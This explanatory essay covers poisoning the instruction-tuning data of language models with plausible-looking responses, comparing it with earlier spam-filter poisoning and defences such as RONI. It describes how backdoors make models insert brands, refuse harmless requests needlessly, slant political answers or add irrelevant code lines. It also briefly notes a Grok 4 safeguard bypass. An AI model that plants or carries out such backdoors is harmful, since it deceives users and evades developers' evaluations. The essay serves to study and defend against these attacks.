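# Instruction-tuning data poisoning with plausible, correct-looking responses

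## What is instruction tuning, and how can its data be poisoned?

Instruction tuning is a stage in making a chatbot. A developer takes a language model that can already continue text and trains it to follow instructions, using pairs of instructions and responses. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to alter what the trained model does. Since 2023, researchers have shown that adding a fairly small number of pairs can make an instruction-tuned model advertise a brand, refuse harmless requests or take a side on a political topic. This can work even when each added response is plausible, meaning that it is fluent, answers its instruction and would get past a reviewer.

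People who attacked spam filters in the 2000s faced a similar constraint, because any email they got into the training data was labeled "spam". It is an open question how much having to write correct-looking responses limits attackers of language models, and whether it limits them more or less than the spam label limited those earlier attackers.

### How a model learns from pairs

Given some text, a pretrained language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions reliably. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

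In instruction tuning, a model learns to follow instructions from pairs of instructions and responses. A typical pair comes from Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers released in March 2023. In the copy hosted on Hugging Face, one instruction is "Give three tips for staying healthy." The response recommends a balanced diet with plenty of fruit and vegetables, regular exercise, and enough sleep at consistent hours.

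Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the given response becomes more probable after the given instruction. Write x for the instruction and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the response. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the response. If the model gives the next token of the response a probability of 0.1, the loss at that position is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Nothing in the formula measures whether the response is true, fair or complete, so the model learns whatever regularities the responses share, wanted or not.

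Alpaca picked up a trait from its training responses without any poisoning. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instruction-response pairs written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate about 52,000 more in the same style. They then tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the generated pairs. The tuned model's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to text-davinci-003's short answers. The loss has no term for length, so the model learned to be brief from the responses themselves.

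Alpaca's data cost less than $500 and its first training run less than $100. In a blind comparison by five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Its low cost, open data and decent performance made it convenient for poisoning research. But it was a small model that its makers restricted to academic use, and models of 2026 are far stronger, so an attack on Alpaca is better evidence about how poisoning works than about any current product.

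### Why a few examples go a long way

Instruction tuning may need fewer than 52,000 pairs. *LIMA* (2023) describes a set of 1,000, with varied instructions but responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that the model trained on them was the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA.

*LIMA* proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. According to the hypothesis, a thousand examples are enough because the model has little left to learn. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later work that supports much of this, finding that base and tuned models differ mostly in a small set of stylistic tokens. The review also argues that reasoning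 ability may go deeper than the hypothesis suggests.

If a thousand training pairs can set a model's manner of responding, a few hundred can plausibly change it. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) calls this small data requirement "a double-edged sword" because organisations can change a model's behaviour with very little training, and so can anyone who can alter the training set. The hypothesis implies that manner should be easier to change than knowledge or skills. Manner includes tone, what the model mentions and when it declines to answer. Unfortunately, an attacker using plausible responses would mostly want to change these behaviours.

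### The vocabulary of poisoning

A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker placed, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. In a dataset the size of Alpaca, 1% is 520 pairs and 0.1% is 52. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) uses 1% as its main setting and replaces clean pairs with an equal number of poisoned ones, so the dataset stays the same size. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, instead adds poisoned pairs to the clean dataset. At rates this low, both methods give nearly the same poisoning rate.

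The percentage of poisoned examples can mislead when datasets differ in size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as datasets grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must corrupt a certain share of the data, which for the larger models would mean millions of documents, according to Fortune (2025). The planted behaviour was a burst of gibberish, which is harmless and easy to recognise, so the finding may not carry over to subtler behaviours. It is still a good reason to look at the count of poisoned examples as well as the rate. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker's budget as a count, 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool.

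Most attacks plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a task. The earliest attacks on language models used meaningless strings of characters as triggers, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Wan and colleagues use a name, and the poisoned model misjudges texts that contain it. Yan and colleagues use a topic, so any question about a certain politician sets off the behaviour, however the user words it. In *PoisonForge*, the trigger is a whole kind of task.

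This widening matters for who gets hurt. Somebody has to put a meaningless string into the input on purpose, but ordinary users set off a topic trigger just by asking about the topic. (Strictly speaking, Yan and colleagues note, theirs is a "targeted poisoning attack", and they use the word "backdoor" loosely.)

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Each study defines the behaviour for itself:

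- *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) counts the responses to a targeted task that contain the attacker's content.
- *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* counts responses that mention a chosen brand, once per response however often the name recurs.
- Yan and colleagues, when they study slanted answers, have ChatGPT rate the sentiment of each response.

A 40% result therefore doesn't mean the same thing in each of these studies. It also means little without the clean model's result for comparison. Before any poisoning, Alpaca answered 10% of Yan and colleagues' questions about abortion negatively, so an attack that scored 10% would have had no effect.

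### What the attacker can and cannot do

Studies of poisoned instruction data largely share a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about an attacker's aims and powers. The attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training set. An honest developer then trains the model in the usual way, and honest users ask it questions. Yan and colleagues assume the attacker can't control the training algorithm or how the finished model is run. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* also gives the attacker no access to the victim's model.

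*PoisonForge* places the most restrictions on its attacker, who cannot change the pretrained weights, the training algorithm, the order of the training data or the system prompt (standing text that an operator places ahead of a user's input). The poisoned model must also do about as well as a clean one on other tasks, since a general drop in quality would reveal the attack.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that studies most often assume the attacker can add training data. Other studies assume the attacker can edit a model's weights directly, publish a tampered add-on module, or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. These attackers either control more of the system or are themselves the fine-tuning service's customers.

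Experiments give data-only attackers more advantages than their formal restrictions suggest. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack in advance. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly put poisoned examples straight into the training set, while many documented pipelines first score data for quality and screen it for harmful content. Examples that fail the screening have no effect on the model, so most published success rates show how well an attack works once its examples are in the training set, but not how likely they are to get there.

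The attacker usually writes the response as well as the instruction. This gives them label control, the power to decide the label or response attached to a training input, which the attacker of a spam filter did not have.

### Who could be in that position

Crowd workers are the most obvious potential attackers. Some projects collect instruction data from volunteers who can sign up anonymously, which *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes as increasing the risk.

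Paid annotators could also poison the data, whether a whole firm is malicious or only one employee. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mentions that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though it adds that the practical feasibility is "less well studied". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing upwards of 10,000 contractors audit their staff for such shortcuts. The contractors were accused of cutting corners, not sabotage, but the report suggests that some workers submit material their employer does not want and that employers catch at least some of them.

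An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset, promote it and wait for a developer to adopt it. This is one of two routes that Yan and colleagues describe; the other is an annotation service. Fendley and colleagues report more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face. Publishing is the more realistic route for a dataset like Alpaca. A machine wrote nearly all of it, so crowd workers had no chance to tamper with the original, but anyone can upload an altered copy.

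Ordinary users may also contribute to the training data. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI used prompts that customers had typed into its website, and that academic collections invite anyone to submit tasks. A user who supplies only the prompt has less power than an annotator, because somebody else may write the response. Wan and colleagues argue that poisoned examples with correct labels would still work in that case, because the victim would give the prompts the same labels.

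Data poisoning happens before the model is finished, whereas jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections attack a finished model through its input. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the attack works only if that text is in the input at the time. Poisoning changes the model's parameters. The user is innocent, and a developer who inspects the inputs will find no foreign instruction in them. Yan and colleagues consider poisoning attacks more persistent and harder to detect for that reason.

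### Has it happened?

A short search of public reporting up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of a deployed model poisoned through plausible instruction pairs, though there have been warnings and related incidents.

The closest thing to a backdoor in a commercial product was in Grok 4, a model from xAI. According to the security firm Lakera, typing one particular X handle was enough to remove the model's safeguards when it was released. Lakera thinks the likely cause was training data full of jailbreak prompts that people had posted on X. It inferred this from the model's behaviour, and the suspected material is social-media posts, not instruction data.

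There are also deliberate campaigns. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that gather training text. It was unclear how many sites had joined or whether AI companies filter the material out. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to a covert trade in false data and backdoors, but the summary is AI-generated and names no model or dataset.

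Some incidents called poisoning probably involve no training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Developers do not normally retrain a large model that fast, so the chatbots more likely looked the page up.

Security companies nonetheless treat training data as a possible route of attack. *Trained to betray*, Microsoft research by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model files could cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face. Malware differs from a poisoned pair, but this case shows that a malicious upload can become popular. The same page reports that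 none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning occurs.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety. A backdoored model behaves normally on most inputs, so standard evaluations can miss the backdoor. A slant on one topic could just as well come from ordinary training data, as it did in Alpaca's answers on abortion. A developer who found poisoned pairs might also prefer to delete them quietly. But it may be that hardly anyone has tried the attack. Everything known so far about plausible poisoned pairs comes from experiments in which researchers played the attacker.

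## What could the attacker of a spam filter control?

In the 2000s, the attacker of a spam filter wrote the email, but the victim's side labeled it. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues worked out how much damage such an attacker could still do to SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads.

In most earlier attacks, spammers disguised suspicious words or added innocent ones to get their emails past a filter that was already trained. Nelson and colleagues instead attacked the training data, mostly to make the filter block legitimate email ("ham").

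### The contamination assumption

The study assumes that the attacker can send emails that the victim will use for training, which it calls the contamination assumption. It also assumes that the attacker can put anything in the body of these emails but can't choose their headers, which record details such as the sender and route, and that the victim always trains on these emails as spam.

Filters need regular retraining because both spam and ordinary email change, so an attacker can easily get emails into the training set. Some organisations retrain on everything they receive. Others have people label a training set by hand, and these people will mark the attack emails as spam "because they genuinely are spam", as Nelson and colleagues put it. An organisation that retrains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, though the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter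 gets wrong. The study doesn't cover the case where somebody inspects the training data and deletes the attack emails.

Careful labelling therefore doesn't prevent the attack. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a thesis that extends the 2008 experiments, Nelson (2010) points out that the attack works even though the spam labels are correct. Researchers now call this clean-label poisoning, meaning that every label is the one a careful human would give.

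The same group later described the labels differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a retrospective that Nelson co-wrote, refers to tricky messages that lack a traditional advertising pitch but that a user would "probably mislabel as spam". Whether the label is correct depends on what counts as spam. An unsolicited email from a stranger that contains a large part of the dictionary advertises nothing, but few people would file it as legitimate mail.

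### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, such as words, parts of web addresses and pieces of the header. It records whether a token occurs in an email but not how often. Each token w then gets a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. A token that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1.

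Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens, so SpamBayes pulls them towards 0.5. With its default settings, the smoothed score is

f(w) = (0.5 + N(w)·P(w)) / (1 + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w. To judge a new email, the filter takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest with a standard statistical test. The result runs from 0 to 1. By default the filter labels an email ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues count "unsure" as a misclassification too, because a user who has to sort through unsure emails gets little benefit from the filter.

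Suppose the training set has 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam emails, and one word occurs in 100 of the ham emails and in no spam. Its raw score is 0, which makes it strong evidence of ham. The attacker now sends 100 emails containing the word, and the victim trains on them as spam. N_S rises to 1,100 and N_S(w) to 100, so the score becomes

1,000·100 / (1,000·100 + 1,100·100) ≈ 0.48.

This falls in the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer helps a legitimate email get through.

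The scores of rare words change much more. A word that occurred in a single ham email starts with a smoothed score of 0.25, and the same 100 attack emails raise it to about 0.98. Huang and colleagues explain that this matters because the next email will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear. SpamBayes also scores each token separately, so a single long email can shift thousands of scores.

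The attack can lower the scores of words that the attacker leaves out. For example, a word that occurs in 50 ham and 100 spam emails starts with a raw score of 0.67. The 100 attack emails raise N_S but not N_S(w), so the score falls to about 0.65.

Because the attacker's emails are always labeled as spam, they mostly cause the filter to block good mail. Training on them raises the spam scores of the words they contain. It helps real spam get through only by slightly lowering the scores of words they omit.

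Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, had already found that that benefit can be slight. The test used a different filter, which retrained itself on every email, and flooded it with spam emails that each contained one random made-up word, to dilute the scores of real spam words. It took 341,700 of these emails to get 101 of 3,417 real spam emails delivered, or more than 3,000 attack emails for each one. The flood also made the filter slightly better at recognising ham. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical.

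### Blocking almost everything

Training on attack emails labelled as spam mainly makes a filter misclassify good mail, so Nelson and colleagues made that the goal. In their dictionary attack, each email contains a huge number of words that the victim's legitimate correspondents are likely to use. The attacker doesn't have to guess those words very well, because the email can include nearly every word. This weakens a 2002 argument by Paul Graham, who popularised this kind of filter, that spammers could not guess the innocent words peculiar to each recipient, such as the names of friends.

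The main experiment used a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails, about 1%. Nelson gives the share of ham that the filter then misclassified:

- 18% when the attack emails contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words;
- 37% when they contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups (the 2008 paper has 36%);
- 96% in a simulation where they contained every possible token.

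The Usenet list did better than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Nelson judged that even at 18%, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

A spammer wants people to see spam, but this attack doesn't make the filter let any through. The spammer benefits only if victims react to missing mail by switching the filter off, or at least by searching their spam folders. Nelson and colleagues describe the direct effect on spam as marginal. In a later test with training sets of about 1,000 emails, Nelson found that the attack made the filter catch more spam. When 1% of the emails were attack emails with Usenet words, the filter caught 99% of spam instead of 80%, but recognised only 47% of ham instead of 97%.

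The attack is also conspicuous because its emails are so long. Fewer than 1% of the ham emails in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens. When attack emails made up 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. Measuring the poisoning rate by number of emails therefore makes the attack look much smaller than it was.

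In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. Nelson doubted that a size limit would be enough, since an attacker could spread the words over more emails. Nelson also noted that real messages might be longer than those in the test collection, which had lost many of its attachments.

Mason had also co-written a 2004 report on a similar attack. According to Graham-Cumming, adding common English words to spam in the training and test data cut a filter's precision (the share of emails marked as spam that really are spam) from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Mason had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. Nelson's thesis reproduces a few real emails made up of strings of unrelated words. These might have been attempts, but far too few had arrived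 to poison a large commercial filter.

### Blocking one email

The focused attack is much less conspicuous. The attacker wants the victim to miss one particular email and knows something about what it will contain. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor tries to stop a rival's bid from arriving by sending spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The attack emails can be ordinary in length because they only need to affect one message.

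In the 2008 experiment, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker used 100 attack emails and could guess half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

Nelson later repeated the test with an inbox of 10,000 emails and used only targets longer than 100 tokens. With half the words, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter misclassify more than 90% of the targets. The gap between 32% and 90% suggests that the result depends a good deal on the choice of targets and on how the experimenters model the attacker's knowledge. Both versions show that an attacker with partial knowledge and a fixed, truthful label can make the filter misclassify a chosen email.

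### Rejecting emails that do harm

The researchers' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the email and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a set of emails with known labels. If the email causes too many extra errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues used 20 emails for training and 50 for checking, and averaged over five random draws. Every dictionary-attack email reduced the number of correctly recognised ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam emails reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these two values caught every attack email and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

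A larger trial in Nelson's thesis again caught all the dictionary emails, but RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, and the share of ham that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary emails had been making it less accurate. Testing every email also takes a lot of computing, and RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look unfamiliar.

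RONI did badly against the focused attack, removing 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, the filter still sent 66% of the targets to spam, down from 86% without the defence. RONI can detect damage only on the emails it uses for checking, and the target is a future email that may resemble none of them. Standard evaluations can miss a language model's backdoor for much the same reason.

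The researchers also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Under a dictionary attack, this kept ham out of the spam folder, but the filter then labeled almost all spam "unsure", which partly helped the spammer.

### What if the attack emails count as ham?

Nelson and colleagues said that the spam-only rule was a restriction they had chosen, and that attack emails labelled as ham "could enable more powerful attacks that place spam in a user's inbox". They tested this idea in a follow-up chapter, *Misleading Learners* (2009), and Nelson's thesis gives the details.

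The new attack uses emails that the researchers call pseudospam. The body is innocent text, such as a newspaper article or a book passage, while the header resembles that of the spam the attacker plans to send later. Some users won't consider such an email offensive enough to mark as spam, and others won't bother to correct the filter before it retrains. The filter then learns to associate the attacker's headers with ham. This relaxes both of the original restrictions to some extent, because the attacker needs both recognisable headers and a ham label.

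Nelson again started with 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Without an attack, the filter misclassified about 10% of the attacker's later spam, counting "unsure" as an error. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified more than 80%. The attack hardly helped other people's spam, because it had different headers.

Nelson then repeats the experiment with the same kind of email labelled as spam. As the number of attack emails grew, the share of ordinary spam that the filter let through or marked as unsure rose to nearly 15%, with little effect on ham. Nelson calls this rise surprising. A likely cause is the dilution shown in the toy example, because these emails add to the spam count without containing the usual spam words. Labelling the attack emails as ham helped spam far more, though the comparison is rough because that experiment measured the attacker's own spam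 and this one measured spam in general.

Nelson admits that the case for pseudospam is "less compelling" than for the other two attacks, because pseudospam relies on users accepting the emails as ham. It is still the closest of the three to poisoning with plausible responses, because in both the attacker gets a useful label by writing something that a reviewer has little reason to reject.

### Three ways to classify an attack

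The researchers organised these attacks with a scheme that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, had proposed two years before the SpamBayes study. It asks three things about an attack:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The 2006 paper counts errors of every kind here, while the SpamBayes study narrows the term to good emails that the filter blocks.
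- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a small group. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs, and there are degrees in between.

Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, notes that three dimensions with two options each give eight classes of attack. All the attacks on SpamBayes are causative. The table shows Nelson's results for training sets of 10,000 emails, of which about 1% are attack emails.

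| Attack | Label in training | Violation | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, Usenet words | Spam | Availability | Indiscriminate | 37% of ham misclassified |
| Focused, half the words known | Spam | Availability | Targeted | Over 90% of target emails misclassified |
| Pseudospam | Ham | Integrity | Targeted | Over 80% of the attacker's spam misclassified |

The two attacks with spam labels violate availability, and the one with ham labels violates integrity. The 2006 scheme has no separate dimension for labels, but Huang and colleagues later added "class limitations", which specify whether an attacker can tamper with harmful examples, harmless ones or both. They assumed that outsiders can usually create only harmful examples.

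NIST, the US standards agency, still sorts attackers' goals into availability, integrity and privacy, according to the OECD. These categories fit language models less neatly than they fit spam filters. A poisoned model that refuses harmless requests has an availability problem, much like a filter that blocks good mail. But when a poisoned model inserts a brand name into an answer, there is no harmful input that it should have stopped.

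### Who decides the label?

The spam-only rule depended on who used the filter. SpamBayes served individuals and small organisations, and Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that such users would deliberately corrupt their own filter. They also thought it hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, and easier to trick them into marking odd but harmless messages as spam. Attacks that needed spam to be labelled as ham therefore seemed unrealistic to them, so they concentrated on attacks that make the filter block good mail.

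They made an exception for webmail, where anyone can open an account and many users may be malicious. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for how much spam got through as a result.

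Unlike the attacker of SpamBayes, these spammers could control labels, and they used that control to attach false ones. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new filter with the previous one, and testing it on a fixed set of known emails before release. With the limit on contributions, a spammer needs more accounts to have the same effect through false labels.

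## What counts as a correct response?

A spam filter learns from two labels, and a careful person can usually tell which one an email deserves. An instruction such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", however, has thousands of acceptable responses. Researchers took the term "clean-label" from work on classifiers and also use it for instruction tuning, where it loses part of its meaning.

### How the term changed

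The term "clean-label" comes from work on image classifiers. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) describes an attacker who alters a picture of, say, a dog so slightly that people still see the same dog. Somebody else then labels it "dog". But the network represents the altered picture much as it represents one particular picture of a fish, so after training on the altered picture, it labels that fish "dog" too.

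The researchers ran this test 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and retrained only the last layer of a large network. The attack worked every time, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average, which leaves an accuracy-based defence like RONI very little to detect. The attack was harder when they retrained every layer of a smaller network, where it needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

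For Shafahi and colleagues, "clean-label" requires that the label look right to an expert observer and that the attacker have no control over labelling. Most earlier studies gave the attacker some control, which rules out any dataset that human reviewers label by eye. An attacker who doesn't need this control can put pictures online and wait for somebody to collect them. In another of Shafahi and colleagues' examples, a retailer emails a company's staff so that the company's spam filter will block a competitor, much like the focused attack on SpamBayes. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also treats the lack of control over labelling as the critical difference from other poisoning.

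In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) require only that every poisoned example appear correctly labelled to a human. They list several earlier names for much the same idea, including "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable". They were concerned that inspection would expose mislabelled examples. They hid 100 poisoned images, most of them mislabelled, among 50,000 and ranked the whole set with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, some of them obviously mislabelled. Correct labels remove that clue, but they also make the attack harder, because a model that can already recognise a bird can classify the image without learning the trigger.

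Wan and colleagues brought the term "clean-label" to instruction tuning for tasks that still have fixed labels, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Their clean-label examples must have outputs that are "correct and valid". *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* deals with open-ended questions, which have no "ground-truth labels". It treats the response as the label and requires the response to be meaningful, grammatical and a reply to the instruction. An attacker couldn't use random words, for example.

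The attacker in that study also writes the response. In the image work, other people did the labelling, so the label was bound to be one that people would give. For free-form responses, researchers still required the label to look right but no longer required someone other than the attacker to supply it. The same term therefore covers both attackers who control the label and attackers who don't.

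### Can anyone measure it?

Fendley and colleagues propose a measure called human label disagreement. Write ℓ(x) for the label attached to a poisoned input x, and h(x) for the label a person would give it. Then

HLD = Σ 1[ℓ(x) ≠ h(x)],

where the sum runs over the poisoned examples and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. (The review prints the indicator the other way round, so that its sum counts agreements. The version here fits the name.) If an attacker submits 100 reviews marked positive and a careful reader would call four of them negative, the disagreement is 4, or 4% of the poisoned examples.

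The measure treats clean-label as a matter of degree, whereas most papers describe an attack as either clean or dirty. But collecting human labels is laborious, and Fendley and colleagues say that researchers usually assume instead that if nobody can see a change in an example, nobody would change its label. This assumption works fairly well for images but badly for text, where adding the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so researchers tend to use synonyms or paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning. Only 15 of the 65 papers in the review deal with clean labels.

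Human label disagreement is not a useful measure for free text if any difference in wording counts as disagreement. If 100 people each wrote three health tips, probably no two responses would match word for word, so honest data would score as badly as poisoned data. A natural alternative is to count the responses that a reviewer would reject. Reviewers also reject some honest responses, so this count would need to be compared with the count for clean data.

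This repair changes what the measure implies about the attacker. An attacker who must use correct labels has no choice when each input has only one. But if thousands of responses are acceptable, the attacker can choose among them and steer the model a great deal while still scoring zero. The result also depends on what the reviewer is asked to check.

### Four requirements

Papers on poisoned instruction data use words like "valid", "correct" and "natural" for at least four different requirements:

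- The response is fluent.
- It answers the instruction.
- It is true and balanced.
- The poisoned example would still do its work if the developer replaced the response.

Most studies test fluency, often with software. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* uses three automatic scores for its poisoned responses. The first is perplexity, which is lower for text to which a language model assigns a higher probability. The second is a coherence score, which measures how closely a response is related to its instruction. The third is MAUVE, which measures how similar a set of responses is to the original set.

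Perplexity, coherence and MAUVE do not measure whether a response is true. The needless refusals had a perplexity of 3.68, slightly better than the 3.90 of the original responses, and their coherence was nearly as high (0.59 against 0.62). Only MAUVE, which compares whole sets of responses, showed a clear difference (0.34 against 1.00). Oddly, responses with the brand name inserted at random scored higher on coherence (0.58) than responses that worked it in naturally (0.51), presumably because the random insertions left the rest of the text unchanged.

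*PoisonForge* has a second language model rate how naturally each response includes the attacker's content. Its target tasks are all creative, such as writing a poem from a title, because a year or a country can go unnoticed in a poem but would stand out in a maths answer. Some of the poisoned pairs contain the same place name in capital letters five times, which a human reviewer might well question, so the paper's claim that they are indistinguishable from ordinary pairs seems too strong.

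Truth and balance are harder to check. Yan and colleagues read some of their poisoned model's answers and found the bias difficult to identify without looking things up. They call their training examples valid pairs of instructions and responses, but later explain that a quality filter can catch them because instruction and response are mismatched. Both descriptions can be right if "valid" means fluent and on topic, and "mismatched" means slanted in a way the instruction didn't specify.

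### What if the developer replaces the response?

An example shows why Wan and colleagues expect correctly labelled poison to survive relabelling. Suppose an attacker submits favourable film reviews that all mention the same name, each marked "positive". The developer distrusts the labels, deletes them and hires an annotator, who reads the reviews and marks them all "positive". The training data are now the same as before, so the model will learn the same link between the name and the positive label. That link comes from the attacker's choice of reviews, which relabelling doesn't change. A human label disagreement score of zero means that relabelling by that annotator changes nothing.

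This follows from the definition and needs no experiment, but it does depend on annotators agreeing. The examples Wan and colleagues ended up with were often only marginally positive. Their search also turned up many reviews wrongly labeled "positive", which they removed by hand. A different annotator might mark some of the borderline reviews negative, which would probably weaken the attack.

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) supports this reasoning with an experiment that involved no attacker. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a small annotation always marked the right option. Every training answer was correct, and relabeling would not have changed any of them. When the researchers moved the annotation to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without annotations. Correct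 labels could not prevent this, because following the annotation and solving the problem gave the same answer on every training question.

If the bias lies in the response, replacing the response should remove it. The instruction "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" is harmless, and an honest annotator would answer it honestly. In a control that comes close to testing this, Yan and colleagues trained one model on questions about Biden with slanted responses, and another on the same questions with ordinary responses from the same teacher model. The first model answered 44.5% of test questions about Biden negatively, the second 0.5%, and a model trained on neither set 0%. For questions about OpenAI, the figures were 72%, 4% and 6%. When the planted behaviour was an irrelevant line of code, it appeared in 39.6% of programs from the model trained on poisoned responses and in none from the model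 trained on ordinary ones.

The questions alone had no effect, so the attack depended on controlling the responses. A developer who accepts instructions from strangers but writes all the responses would remove that control, provided that whoever writes the new responses doesn't share the attacker's slant.

Doing this to an existing dataset is less attractive because the developer doesn't know which responses are poisoned and would have to replace all 52,000. Yan and colleagues mention regenerating every response with a language model as a possible defence, but they did not try it because a new source of responses could greatly change the quality of the data.

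### Five cases

The table applies the four requirements to five kinds of poisoned example. In the last column, the "no" entries for the political answer and the code have experimental support from the control just described. The "no" entries for the brand and the refusal are supported only by the argument.

| Poisoned example | Fluent? | Answers the instruction? | True and balanced? | Survives a new response? |
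|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, marked positive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer that names a brand | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Needless refusal with a reason | Yes | No | No | No |
| One-sided political answer | Yes | Yes | Not balanced | No |
| Code with an irrelevant line | Yes | Yes | Nothing false | No |

Only the positive review would meet both original conditions for "clean-label". It is also the closest to the spam filter's rule, because the attacker needs to choose only the input.

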